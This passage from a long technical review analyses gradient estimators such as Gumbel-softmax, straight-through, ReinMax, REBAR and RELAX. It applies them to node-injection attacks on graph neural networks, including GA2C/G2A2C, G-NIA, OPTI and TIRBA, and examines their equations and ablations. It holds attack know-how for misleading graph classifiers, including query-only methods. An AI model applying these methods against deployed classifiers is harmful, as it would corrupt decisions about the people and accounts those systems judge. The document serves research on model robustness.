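People choose the temperature by trial. Jang and colleagues usually start high and lower it during training, to no less than 0.5 in one of their experiments. Maddison and colleagues kept it fixed and found 2/3 to be the best single value for choices among two, four or eight options. They also prove that for n options, the distribution of the relaxed sample has no peak in the interior of the simplex if the temperature is at or below $1/(n-1)$. For a binary feature this limit is 1, which is also the temperature in GA2C. The toy gradient has the wrong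 sign at this temperature, so staying within the limit does not guarantee a good gradient. For a choice among the 2,708 nodes of Cora, the limit is below 0.0004, but Maddison and colleagues say that much higher temperatures work when there are many options.

### Choosing several options at once

Gumbel-top-k lets an attacker with a feature budget of 20 select exactly 20 features, whereas drawing each feature independently might only get close to 20. It adds Gumbel noise to every logit and takes the $k$ largest noisy logits instead of only the largest.

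The result is the same as drawing $k$ options one after the other without replacement. We can show this by converting each total into a waiting time, $e^{-(\theta_i + g_i)}$, so that the largest total becomes the shortest wait. These waits are exponentially distributed with rates $e^{\theta_i}$. Exponential waits are memoryless, so after the first arrival, the remaining waits are distributed as if they had just started. In the example with three options, the two largest totals belong to options 2 and 1, in that order. The probability of drawing them in this order is $0.245 \cdot \frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 0.22$.

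A program can relax the choice of $k$ options by applying the softmax $k$ times, each time suppressing the options it has already picked, and adding up the results. G-NIA, the attack by Tao and colleagues, uses Gumbel-top-k in this way to stay within its budgets.

### The straight-through estimator

An attacker who queries a real classifier has to submit a 0 or a 1 for each word feature, not a relaxed value such as 0.58, because a document either contains a word or doesn't. The straight-through estimator rounds the relaxed sample in the forward pass and treats the rounding as the identity in the backward pass. The objective therefore receives a 0 or a 1, while the gradient flows through the relaxed sample. Jang and colleagues recommend this for tasks that require discrete values, such as the actions in reinforcement learning.

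An older form of the estimator does without Gumbel noise. The program draws $b$ with probability $p$ and then acts as if a small change in $p$ had changed $b$ by the same amount. For the toy loss, the estimate is

$$f'(b)\,p(1-p) = \begin{cases} -0.9 \cdot 0.21 = -0.189 & \text{if } b = 0 \\ \phantom{-}1.1 \cdot 0.21 = 0.231 & \text{if } b = 1 \end{cases}$$

The average is $0.7 \cdot (-0.189) + 0.3 \cdot 0.231 = -0.063$, which is three times the size of the true gradient, 0.021, and has the opposite sign. More draws would not help, because the average itself is wrong. Training would settle at $p = 0.45$, where the expected loss is 0.2475, compared with 0.2025 for the best policy.

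The cause is the same as with gradients on edges. The slope of the loss at $b = 0$ is -0.9, so a linear estimate is that switching the bit on lowers the loss by 0.9, but it actually raises the loss by 0.1.

With Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass, the average is -0.032 at temperature 1, still with the wrong sign. As the temperature falls towards 0, the average approaches the true gradient in this example, because the estimator ends up weighting the slopes at 0 and 1 equally, and for a parabola the mean of the two slopes equals the real change. This is not true of every function. For $f(b) = b^3$, the slopes are 0 and 3, so the estimator would predict a change of 1.5 instead of the real 1. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues that the bias of the straight-through Gumbel-softmax generally does not vanish at low temperatures, though the parabola is an exception.

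The straight-through step can be useful even though it biases the gradient. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) describes a model that turns human movement into a sequence of discrete codes. Without the straight-through step, the model's final reconstruction error was 0.99 instead of 0.36, and 323 of the 512 codes went unused. The model always uses hard codes after training, so training it on soft ones creates a mismatch between training and use.

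### Estimators that correct the bias

Using the slopes at both ends of a change can reduce the error. The ReinMax estimator, from 2023, computes only the slope at the option drawn, but weights it so that the average over many draws matches a formula containing both slopes. For the toy loss, ReinMax gives exactly 0.021 on average. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe it as a step from Euler's method, which extrapolates from one slope, to Heun's method, which averages the slopes at both ends. AtkSE similarly averages five gradients along an edge's path from 0 to 1.

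However, ReinMax's gradient is noisier. In a network that compressed images into discrete codes, its standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the plain straight-through estimator. Wang and Bui reduce this variation with a technique called Gumbel-Rao, which averages over several noise draws that all lead to the same discrete choice. This makes the estimator about three times slower. Their versions trained such networks better than ReinMax did, but are somewhat more biased.

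REBAR and RELAX start instead from the score function, which is unbiased, and use a relaxation only to reduce its noise. Let $z = \ell + L$ be the noisy logit, so that $b = 1$ if $z > 0$, and let $\tilde{z}$ be a second noisy logit, drawn from those that lead to the same $b$. For any differentiable function $c$, the estimate is

$$\big[f(b) - c(\tilde{z})\big]\,\nabla \log p(b) + \nabla c(z) - \nabla c(\tilde{z})$$

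where $p(b)$ is the probability of the bit drawn. If $c(\tilde{z})$ is close to $f(b)$, the bracket is small, and so is the noise it causes. The last two terms restore what the subtraction removed on average. Like the critic's prediction, $c$ serves as a baseline, but it may depend on the action because of this correction.

In REBAR, $c$ is the objective evaluated at the relaxed sample and multiplied by an adjustable factor. Because the resulting estimate is unbiased at every temperature, Tucker and colleagues tune the temperature automatically during training to minimise the noise. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) proves that RELAX, which trains a neural network to serve as $c$, is also unbiased. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) notes that REBAR is a special case of RELAX.

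A black-box attacker can't use REBAR directly, because it has to evaluate the objective on fractional inputs and differentiate it there. RELAX needs only the value $f(b)$ at the discrete choice, so the objective can be the output of a classifier that accepts only whole features. However, *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) describes a version of RELAX that adds the learned network to the relaxed objective instead of replacing that objective with the network, which again requires the objective's slope. Tucker and colleagues suggest replacing the objective in REBAR with a learned, differentiable Q-function, which would make the method usable in reinforcement learning.

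The table compares the estimators on the toy loss at $p = 0.3$, where the true gradient is 0.021. The standard deviations are for a single draw.

| Estimator | Needed from $f$ | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | value at $b$ | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Score function, average loss as baseline | value at $b$ | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| RELAX | value at $b$ | 0.021 | depends on $c$ |
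| REBAR | value at $b$, value and slope at fractional inputs | 0.021 | depends on tuning |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | slope at fractional inputs | -0.010 | 0.07 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | slope at $b$ | -0.032 | 0.17 |
| Plain straight-through | slope at $b$ | -0.063 | 0.19 |
| ReinMax | slope at $b$ | 0.021 | 0.24 |

Straight-through estimators evaluate the objective only at discrete inputs, but they still differentiate it there. If the objective has no slope at those inputs, the estimators have no gradient to pass back. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) calls the straight-through bias especially problematic when the objective is defined only for discrete outputs. It adds that the relaxed objective can't be used directly as a REBAR-style baseline in that case.

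### When the relaxation is worth its bias

For a single bit, the score function with a baseline is the best estimator in the table because it is unbiased and has the least noise. It becomes much noisier when one reward has to train many choices. Suppose the loss is the sum of 1,000 independent toy losses, one per feature, and the baseline is again the average loss. Each feature's estimate uses the total loss, which now also varies with the random choices for the other 999 features. This raises the standard deviation for a single feature from 0.02 to about 0.66, more than 30 times the true gradient. The relaxed estimate's standard deviation stays at 0.07 because the derivative with respect to one feature does not contain the other features' losses. In a real GNN the features interact, so their effects don't separate as cleanly, but the node generator has the same noise problem.

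Jang and colleagues also found a benefit on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers, each with 20 variables of ten options, to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half. The test loss was 73.1 with the score function, 61.8 with plain straight-through, 59.7 with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. Gumbel-softmax also did best at generating whole digits, with a loss of 101.5. The straight-through version reached 107.8, slightly worse than the 107.0 of MuProp, a score-function method with a better baseline. Rounding in the forward pass therefore lost much of the advantage on that task.

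Maddison and colleagues got more even results when they compared the relaxation with score-function estimators that used carefully designed baselines. They trained generative models on two image datasets. The score-function methods had the lower test loss in all 12 comparisons with linear layers, and the relaxation had the lower loss in 11 of 12 with non-linear layers. The relaxation therefore has no general advantage over a well-designed score-function estimator. In all of these experiments, the researchers also knew the objective and could differentiate it, whereas a black-box attacker cannot differentiate the victim model.

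### The formula in the GA2C preprint

GA2C draws each feature with a straight-through version of the relaxed Bernoulli. For feature $i$, let $p_i$ be the average of the node generator's score and the mean of that feature in the target's neighbourhood. The preprint prints the rule as

$$x_i = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log p_i + g)/\tau}} + \frac{1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $g$ is one Gumbel variable and the brackets round down. The standard relaxed Bernoulli has the logit $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ in place of $\log p_i$, and logistic noise, the difference of two Gumbel variables, in place of $g$.

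The change affects how often a feature is on. The printed rule switches it on when $\log p_i + g > 0$, which happens with probability

$$P(g > -\log p_i) = 1 - \exp(-p_i)$$

For $p_i = 0.5$ this probability is 0.39 rather than 0.5. For $p_i = 1$ it is 0.63, so the feature still stays off in more than a third of draws. If the generator gave ten words a $p_i$ of 1, all ten would appear together only about 1% of the time. The error hardly matters for small values, such as $p_i = 0.02$, where the probability is 0.0198. Most words are absent from most documents, so most features should fall in this range. The rule would mainly prevent the generator from producing the same set of words every time. Adjusting the temperature does not help, because it changes the slope but not the point at which the sample rounds to 1.

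This may be only a misprint. The code that Ju and colleagues released for G2A2C requires Pyro, a library for probabilistic models that includes a relaxed Bernoulli with straight-through rounding. An attack that used this function would have the correct probabilities. But the list of required libraries doesn't show whether G2A2C uses it, so it is unclear which rule produced the published results.

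### What happens without Gumbel-softmax

Ju and colleagues also trained GA2C with a plain top-k operation, which activates the features with the highest scores and adds no noise. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after an attack with three injected nodes per target. It also includes the result for G-NIA, which had to use a surrogate model.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
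| None | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| GA2C | 51.8% | 57.1% | 52.8% |
| GA2C with plain top-k | 55.1% | 69.5% | 58.3% |
| G-NIA | 55.3% | 69.3% | 57.2% |

Plain top-k weakens the attack on all three graphs. The attack loses half of its effect on Cora and about a fifth on the other two. It also comes within about a point of G-NIA on every graph, so in this test GA2C's whole lead over G-NIA depends on how it draws the features.

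Ju and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that, with plain top-k, only the selected features receive a gradient. Each update therefore changes only part of the generator's last weight matrix. A harmful word that starts with a low score may never be selected, so its score may never improve.

This is plausible, but the replacement also changes two other things. Without noise, the generator always produces the same features for a given subgraph, so it no longer tries alternatives. It also activates a fixed number of features, while GA2C's normal version can deviate from the budget and incur a penalty. Gumbel-top-k with a straight-through gradient would keep the noise and the wider gradient while fixing the number of features, so it would show how much the exact count matters. The ablation also omits a generator trained with the score function alone, the one method in the comparison that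 certainly needs only the victim's answers.

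## Which function the relaxed gradient passes through

Gumbel-softmax lets an attacker calculate how the sampled features change with the weights of the node generator. Training the generator also requires knowing how the success of the attack changes with the features. If $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights, $x$ for the features and $\mathcal{L}$ for the attack loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}$$

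The relaxation supplies only the second factor. The first must come from a function that the attacker can differentiate. Maddison and colleagues designed their relaxation for problems where such a function exists, so that the loss gradient can propagate back through every step of the computation.

Some attackers have the victim model or a surrogate, and the relaxed gradient runs through that model back to the features and edges. Others receive only rewards from the victim, so the gradient can run only through their own networks.

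### What the victim's slope contributes

Suppose an attacker has generated features $x$, the edge sampler links the node to candidate $j$ with probability $p(j \mid x)$, and the victim's answer gives a reward $R(j, x)$. The expected reward is the sum of $p(j \mid x)\,R(j, x)$ over all candidates, and its slope has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \sum_j \frac{\partial p(j \mid x)}{\partial x}\,R(j, x) \;+\; \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\frac{\partial R(j, x)}{\partial x}$$

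The first sum describes how the features influence the choice of edge. The attacker can estimate it from the edge sampler and the observed rewards. The second sum describes how the features change the damage for a given edge, and it contains the slope of the victim's output.

In the toy example, let the injected node link to the target with probability $p$ and otherwise to an unrelated node. The reward is the drop in the target's score, which is $0.125 - x/4$ for a link to the target and 0 for the other link. The slope of the expected reward is

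$$p'(x)\,(0.125 - x/4) - \frac{p}{4}$$

At $x = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, a sampler that does not depend on $x$ has $p' = 0$, so the slope is -0.125 and comes entirely from the second part. An attacker who differentiates only the sampler gets zero and never learns to lower $x$. If the sampler instead chose the target slightly more often as $x$ increased, with $p' = 0.2$, the first part would be 0.025 and the attacker would raise $x$, even though the full slope is -0.1.

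### The meaning of "gradient-free"

G2A2C trains its own networks by gradient descent, so "gradient-free" means only that it doesn't use the victim model's gradients. In optimisation, the term usually describes methods that use no derivatives at all, such as the genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues compared with RL-S2V, so "free of victim gradients" would be more precise.

An attack's code, as well as its design, determines whether it meets this definition. In an experiment, the victim often runs in the same program as the attacker, so software such as PyTorch tracks derivatives through both unless the programmer cuts the connection or turns tracking off. To meet the definition, the reward must reach the attacker's loss as a plain number, as it would from a real platform.

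### OPTI

The first use of the relaxation is easiest to see in OPTI, an attack by Tao and colleagues that solves a separate optimisation problem for each target:

1. Add a node whose features and edge scores are free variables, meaning numbers that the attacker adjusts directly.
2. Turn the edge scores, and the features if they are binary, into nearly discrete choices with Gumbel-top-k, which keeps to the budget.
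3. Run a surrogate GNN on the changed graph and compute the attack loss.
4. Adjust the variables to lower the loss, and repeat until it stops falling.

The loss is the probability of the target's true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If the true class has 0.5 and the others have 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.2. It is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong, so a small drop in confidence that changes the prediction gives the attacker a lower loss than a large drop that doesn't.

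In the main tests, the surrogate was the victim itself, so OPTI had access to the victim's gradients. Tao and colleagues attacked every node of the three graphs in turn, injecting one node with one edge each time. A GCN misclassified 100% of the targets on Reddit, 98.60% on ogbn-products and 94.98% on Citeseer with the larger of the two feature budgets mentioned earlier.

OPTI is presented as a way to explore the upper bound for a single injected node. It only estimates that bound, because gradient descent can miss the best combination of features and edge.

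### G-NIA

OPTI runs a new optimisation for each target, which takes about 1.17 seconds. G-NIA replaces the free variables with two small networks, which are trained on many targets and then used to attack new ones without further optimisation.

The node generator receives the surrogate's representation of the target and two vectors computed from the surrogate's weights, one for the target's true class and one for the most likely wrong class. Tao and colleagues compute these vectors by multiplying the weight matrices of the surrogate's two layers and taking the columns for the two classes. Each column has one number per feature, which roughly measures how much that feature counts towards the class. A feature with a large number in the wrong class's column and a small one in the true class's column is a promising choice. The generator therefore starts with much of the information that a query-based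 attacker has to discover.

Gumbel-top-k makes the discrete choices, as in OPTI. A second network scores the target and its neighbours as possible endpoints for the edge. This network takes as input the new node's features after the surrogate's feature transformation, the representations of the target and the candidate, and the same two class vectors.

Tao and colleagues multiply the Gumbel noise by a factor $\epsilon$ that shrinks during training, so the attack explores at first and later settles on the highest-scoring options. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, option 2 was selected with full noise. With half the noise, the totals are 2.05, 1.75 and -0.15, so option 1 is selected. The choices remain slightly fractional during training, and the attack rounds them only when it is tested.

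After each forward pass, the gradient passes from the loss through the surrogate to the features and the edge, and then into both networks. It also passes back through the edge network to the features, so G-NIA's gradient includes both the features' direct effect on the loss and their effect through the edge. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rates when the attack injects one node with one edge. On Citeseer, that node has the average number of active features.

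| Graph | No attack | OPTI | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.15% | 100% | 99.90% |
| ogbn-products | 21.01% | 98.60% | 98.76% |
| Citeseer | 22.04% | 86.97% | 85.55% |

G-NIA matches OPTI to within 1.5 points on targets it had not seen during training. It leads on ogbn-products by only about three nodes out of 2,100, but this confirms that OPTI's rate isn't a strict upper bound.

Once trained, G-NIA needs 0.00253 seconds per attack, nearly 500 times faster than OPTI. It attacked all the test nodes on Reddit in 5 seconds, while OPTI took 2,333. OPTI's 39 minutes for about 2,000 attacks is hardly prohibitive, though Tao and colleagues call it unbearable. Their comparison also leaves out G-NIA's training, which can take up to 2,000 passes over the training targets, so someone who wants to change the label of a single account would be better off with OPTI.

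G-NIA can also attack several targets with one node. In a test with groups of three nearby targets and a larger edge budget, the GCN misclassified 92.62% of the targets on Reddit, 95.42% on ogbn-products and 63.51% on Citeseer. AFGSM, which uses an approximate formula for the best attack on a GCN, reached 51.86%, 87.34% and 63.22%. G-NIA's trained generator had almost no advantage on Citeseer, the graph with binary features.

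Tao and colleagues also replaced the injected node's features with zeros in the edge network's input, and the misclassification rate on Reddit fell from 99.9% to 62%. This change removes information from the edge network, but it also stops the gradient of the edge choice from reaching the node generator. The test doesn't show how much each effect contributes to the drop.

### The argument from large action spaces

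Tao and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning struggles with huge discrete action spaces, while Gumbel-top-k can optimise thousands of binary features together without making training less stable. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they compare G-NIA with NIPA, which doesn't learn features. A direct test would train the same generator once with the relaxation and once by reinforcement learning.

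The size of the action space is only part of the explanation. G-NIA also has an advantage because it can differentiate the surrogate. On Citeseer, a single backward pass through the surrogate gives a slope for each of the 3,703 features, while a query gives one set of class scores for one complete feature vector. To measure the same slopes by changing one feature at a time, an attacker would need 3,703 queries on top of the first. Gumbel-top-k cannot provide this advantage when the victim returns only scores.

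Ju and colleagues' actor-critic method avoids the problem of size by drawing a single feature vector instead of comparing all possible vectors. This works as long as the policy loss contains the probability of the features drawn, but it is unclear from the published equations whether it does.

### Following the gradient to G2A2C's features

Under the equations printed in the GA2C preprint, gradients from each of the three losses could in principle reach the features $x$ in an attack with one injected node and one edge.

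The policy loss contains the logarithm of the chosen edge's probability. But the new node's features cancel out of the edge-probability formula, and they can't reach any other node until the new node has its first edge.

Ju and colleagues' formula implies one small exception. Its dimensions include the injected node among the candidates, although their text describes a choice among the remaining nodes. If the formula is right, the injected node's own logit depends on its features. With 2,709 equally likely candidates on Cora, this dependence gives the gradient a weight of about 1/2,709. It affects only the probability that the node links to itself, which is unrelated to the target's class.

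The value loss depends on the critic, which takes as input the target's representation and the victim's current scores for the target. The attacker runs the critic before adding the edge, when the isolated node influences neither input, so the gradient of this loss with respect to $x$ is zero. The episode ends after the edge is added, and the critic makes no further prediction.

That leaves the feature loss, whose derivative is the same for every feature:

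$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_f}{\partial x_i} = 2\Big(\sum_k x_k - \beta_f\Big)$$

With 25 active features and a budget of 20, the derivative is 10 for each active feature. It pushes the generator to activate fewer features but contains no information about which features would mislead the victim.

With one edge, then, the printed equations give the features almost no signal from the attack's success unless the policy loss also includes a term for the features.

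A larger edge budget helps only partly. Once the node has its first edge, its features reach nearby nodes and can influence both the next edge and the critic. But the gradient through the edge sampler is only the first part of the slope, so it trains the features to influence the sampler. The value loss trains them to make the return easier to predict, not to increase it.

The policy loss could also send a gradient through the critic if the program didn't treat the advantage as a constant. This gradient would favour features for which the critic predicts more reward, but would also train the critic to overestimate. Standard actor-critic code avoids this by treating the advantage as a constant. In the version by OpenDILab, an open-source reinforcement-learning project, the loss function receives the advantage as an input and multiplies it by the log-probability of the action.

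### Why the implementation probably does more

G2A2C's results are too good to come from such a weak signal. With one edge, it made a GCN misclassify 98.7% of targets on Reddit. In a comparable test, Tao and colleagues copied the features of a random real node from the most likely wrong class and linked the copy to the target or one of its neighbours. The misclassification rate stayed below 14%, so successful features on this graph have to be optimised. G2A2C uses the same edge formula for Reddit's continuous features, so those features cancel too. Keeping the best version of the attacker after each round of testing rewards harmful features, but is unlikely to account for a result near 100%.

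The code may include the features' log-probability in the policy loss. The preprint partly supports this reading, because Ju and colleagues list creating a node as an action and define the policy loss for actions in general. They also say that the features affect later rewards, which a return includes. But they give no formula for the probability of a feature vector.

The reward may also still be connected to the victim's computation, but with the printed loss this would weaken the attack. The policy loss multiplies the advantage $R_t - V(G'_t)$ by $-\log p(a_t \mid G'_t)$, which is never negative, so if the gradient could pass through $R_t$, lowering the loss would change the features to lower the reward. The value loss would only move the return towards the critic's prediction. A connected reward is therefore unlikely to explain the strong results unless the code uses a different loss.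 Such an attack would also be neither gradient-free nor black-box.

The evidence doesn't show which loss the code uses. Ju and colleagues say plain top-k performs poorly because unselected features receive no gradient. This suggests that the gradient passes through the sampled features, which the score function does not require. But the software they list for running G2A2C includes Pyro, which allows both approaches because a program can either differentiate through its straight-through samples or compute their log-probability.

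One could settle the question with a simple experiment, retraining the attacker while the victim runs as a separate program that returns only numbers. If the success rate stayed the same, G2A2C would be gradient-free in the intended sense. Until someone runs it, the missing signal is a gap in the published equations, not a proven error in the attack.

### The same question for TIRBA

TIRBA, a 2026 attack by Lan and Yuan, also combines relaxed features with an actor-critic method. They state that they train it without differentiating through the victim, so if the code follows the paper, no gradient flows from the reward back through the victim to the attacker.

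TIRBA scores possible edges with a neural network that combines the injected node's features with each candidate's representation. With a hidden layer, the features no longer cancel. But the first edge always goes to the target, and every comparison with other attacks allows only one edge. In those tests the edge sampler has nothing to choose, so its probabilities can't train the features either.

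The policy loss must then come from the features' log-probability or be empty. Lan and Yuan say that the sequence of actions begins with drawing a feature vector, which suggests that the loss includes this log-probability, but they give a probability formula only for edges. If the loss omits the features' log-probability, no loss in the one-edge test contains information about which features work, and any success must come from the fixed guidance that makes the features resemble those of another class. If the loss includes it, TIRBA learns by the score function and does not need a differentiable sample.

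### A policy gradient for sampled features

For binary features, the missing term is straightforward. If feature $i$ is on with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, the log-probability of a feature vector is

$$\log \pi_\phi(x) = \sum_i \Big[x_i \log q_i + (1 - x_i)\log(1 - q_i)\Big]$$

and the gradient for the node generator is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)\,\big(R - b\big)\Big]$$

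Here $R$ is the return from all the edges that follow, and $b$ is the critic's prediction before the attacker draws the features. A prediction made after the node has an edge would depend on the features, so it would not be a valid baseline for this action. The edge sampler has its own term, in which $x$ is a fixed input.

The probabilities in the loss must also match those used for drawing. Under the rule printed in the GA2C preprint, a feature with $p_i = 0.5$ is on in only 39% of draws. If the loss nevertheless used 0.5, the derivative with respect to the feature's logit would be 0.5 when it is on and -0.5 when it is off. Its average would be

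$$0.39 \cdot 0.5 - 0.61 \cdot 0.5 = -0.11$$

instead of zero. Without a baseline, a constant reward of 1 would gradually switch the feature off, although the feature made no difference.

Another possible mistake with relaxed samples is to let the sample move with the logit when differentiating its log-density. The noisy logit of a binary feature is $z = \ell + L$, where $L$ is logistic noise, and its density depends only on $z - \ell$. If the program holds $z$ fixed, as the score function requires, the derivative of the log-density with respect to $\ell$ is $2u - 1$, where $u$ is the uniform number that produced the noise. If the program lets $z$ move with $\ell$, the difference is always $L$ and the derivative is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the reward even though the loss includes a log-probability.

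Pyro's straight-through version rounds the sample for the forward pass but computes the log-probability from the unrounded value. The gradient is still correct on average, as long as the program holds that value fixed, because the reward is a function of it. But the gradient is noisier than necessary. The derivative $2u - 1$ has a variance of $1/3$ for any feature, whereas the derivative based on the rounded bit has a variance of $q(1 - q)$. For a word that is on in 2% of draws, that is about 0.02, which is 17 times smaller. On a graph with thousands of rare words, an attacker should compute the log-probability from the rounded bits.

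### Differentiating a model of the reward

A query-based attacker can still use the relaxed gradient by training a network to predict the reward and differentiating that network. *Discrete off-policy policy gradient using continuous relaxations* describes this approach for reinforcement learning in general. The method relaxes a discrete policy so that the gradient can pass through a learned action-value function. It performed comparably to other off-policy methods and needed less tuning.

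In an attack, the learned function would play the same role as G-NIA's surrogate, except that it would learn from the victim model's outputs instead of labelled nodes. It could also mislead the attacker in the same way, because a network can predict rewards well for the feature vectors it has seen and still have the wrong slope between them.

Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017) limit this risk with RELAX, which extends the advantage actor-critic method with a learned function that also depends on the action. They use this function's gradient only to reduce noise. The score function corrects any error on average, so a poor prediction slows training without biasing it.

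G2A2C's critic could not serve this purpose for the first edge, because it predicts while the injected node is still isolated. It would need to take the features and the proposed edge together as input.

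## What unsmooth feedback means and what it explains

In its main test, G2A2C reaches misclassification rates of 33.6% to 49.4% on four graphs with binary features and 74.1% to 98.7% on four with continuous features. Ju and colleagues say this difference demonstrates "the obstacle from the unsmooth feedback during the attack phase". They use the term only once and don't define it. It could refer to the inputs the attacker may submit, the answers the victim returns, or the reward the attacker computes from those answers.

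### Inputs, answers and rewards

The toy victim shows how these differ. Its score with one injected node of value $x$ is $(1.5 + x)/4$, and it predicts "positive" if the score exceeds 0. Suppose an attacker tries four values of $x$, each on the clean graph, where the score is 0.5. A score-based reward is the drop in the score, and a label-based reward is 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise.

| Injected value | Score | Label | Score-based reward | Label-based reward |
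|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | positive | -0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.375 | positive | 0.125 | 0 |
| -1 | 0.125 | positive | 0.375 | 0 |
| -2 | -0.125 | negative | 0.625 | 1 |

Feedback can be unsmooth in three ways:

- The inputs change only in jumps. If the attacker may use only whole numbers, -1.5 is unavailable, although it would be enough to change the class. But the score still shows which way to go.
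- The answers are labels. The attacker then gets the same answer for 2, 0 and -1 and cannot tell that -1 is almost enough.
- The reward arrives only when the class changes. This can happen even if the victim returns scores, because the attacker may compute the reward from the predicted class alone.

When the victim model returns only labels, an attacker who learns from single queries has to use the label-based reward. An attacker who sees scores can choose a better one.

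Inputs that change in jumps are the least serious problem for a policy gradient, because the expected reward still changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities. But the attacker has to sample inputs to learn which work better, and thousands of binary features have far too many combinations to try.

Label-only feedback makes it much harder to improve node features gradually. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a label-only attack that sets the injected node's features at the start and never changes them. The paper leaves optimising them to future work.

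### Rewarding only a change of class

The direct evidence about rewards comes from the GA2C preprint, in which Ju and colleagues replaced the reward based on the victim's loss with one based on the change in accuracy from one graph to the next. For a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the reward is zero unless an edge changes the predicted class. The table gives the GCN's accuracy with three injected nodes per target.

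| Reward | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Based on loss | 51.8% | 57.1% | 52.8% |
| Based on accuracy | 56.4% | 71.3% | 59.8% |

The accuracy-based reward weakens the attack on all three graphs, reducing its effect by 58% on Cora and by about a quarter on the other two. On Cora, three nodes with this reward do slightly less damage than one node with the loss-based reward, which lowers accuracy to 70.8%.

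Ju and colleagues explain that with an accuracy-based reward, an edge gets no immediate reward unless it flips the label. The return still passes credit back to earlier edges, so the delay alone is probably not the main problem. With GA2C's discount of 0.95, an edge added eleven steps before a success still gets a return of 0.57. The bigger difference from a loss-based reward comes when an attempt fails. If one failed attempt lowers the probability of the original class from 0.9 to 0.55 and another leaves it at 0.9, the loss-based rewards add up to 0.49 and 0. The accuracy-based reward is 0 for both, so the attacker can't learn that the first attempt was better. This matters most early in training, when nearly all attempts fail.

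The ablation doesn't rule out every other explanation, because a reward that is usually zero also gives the unweighted feature penalty more influence on training. The critic presumably still received the victim's class scores, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker with only labels would do. Because the preprint uses binary features on all three graphs, the ablation also can't show whether late rewards do more harm with binary features than with continuous ones.

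### The argument about binary features

For unsmooth feedback to explain the gap between the two groups of graphs, four things have to be true:

1. Attacks do less damage on graphs with binary features.
2. Feedback is less smooth on those graphs.
3. This kind of unsmoothness weakens the attack.
4. No other difference between the graphs accounts for the gap.

G2A2C raises the error rate above the clean rate by 16 to 28 percentage points on the graphs with binary features and by 52 to 90 points on the others.

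Whether the feedback is less smooth depends on what "smooth" refers to. G2A2C receives class scores and computes its reward from the loss on all eight graphs, so the two groups of graphs don't differ in the type of answer or reward. They differ only in their inputs, since binary features change in jumps. The reward ablation concerns a different kind of unsmoothness, so it can't support the argument.

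The gap also appears for attacks that don't learn from the victim model's outputs. The table gives the average increase in misclassification rate over the clean graph, in percentage points, calculated from Ju and colleagues' results. Each attack injects one node with one edge.

| Attack | Learns from the victim's answers | Binary features | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, links by Nettack | no | 6.9 | 29.8 |
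| G-NIA with a surrogate | no | 9.7 | 65.8 |
| TDGIA | no | 16.0 | 65.1 |
| G2A2C | yes | 20.0 | 70.2 |

The gap is 49 points for TDGIA and 50 for G2A2C. TDGIA and G-NIA may have trouble turning a surrogate's gradient into binary features, so their results don't rule out that binary features are harder to search for. But the attack with random features doesn't search for features, and it still does over four times as much damage on the graphs with continuous features.

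Lan and Yuan found a similar pattern in their own tests. Injecting one random node raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 19.8% to 23.7% on Cora and from 23.7% to 62.8% on Pubmed. Pubmed has three classes, so guessing would give an error rate of about 67%, only slightly worse than the GCN's after the injection.

### Differences between the graphs

The graphs also differ in their number of classes, their average number of neighbours and the victim's clean error rate, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Amazon Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, and Wiki CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, are similar in all three respects. Both have ten classes and an average of 36 to 37 neighbours per node, and the GCN's clean error rates are 24.4% and 21.3%. Yet G2A2C raises the error rate to 42.2% on Amazon Computers, which has binary features, and to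 86.6% on Wiki CS, which has continuous ones. TDGIA raises it to 39.4% and 84.2%.

The GA2C preprint injects nodes with binary features into Pubmed and the G2A2C paper injects nodes with continuous ones, so the two feature types can be compared on the same graph. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the GCN's error rate with one injected node.

| Attack | Binary features | Continuous features |
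|---|---|---|
| Random features, links by Nettack | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| Generated features, links by Nettack | 7.8 | 31.7 |
| G-NIA with a surrogate | 8.8 | 46.4 |
| GA2C or G2A2C | 17.7 | 52.2 |

The attacks with continuous features are much stronger, even though they could add only one edge, while those with binary features could add as many edges as an average node has. The type of feature therefore seems to matter even on the same graph. But random continuous features are also eight times as damaging as random binary ones, which better feedback cannot explain. The comparison is imperfect because the two papers use different versions of the attack and different feature budgets.

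### How much the features may change

A more likely explanation is that the continuous budgets allow more harmful features. The size of the permitted change matters by itself, since even OPTI, which follows the victim's gradients instead of rewards, fell from 94.98% to 86.97% on Citeseer under the smaller of Tao and colleagues' two feature budgets.

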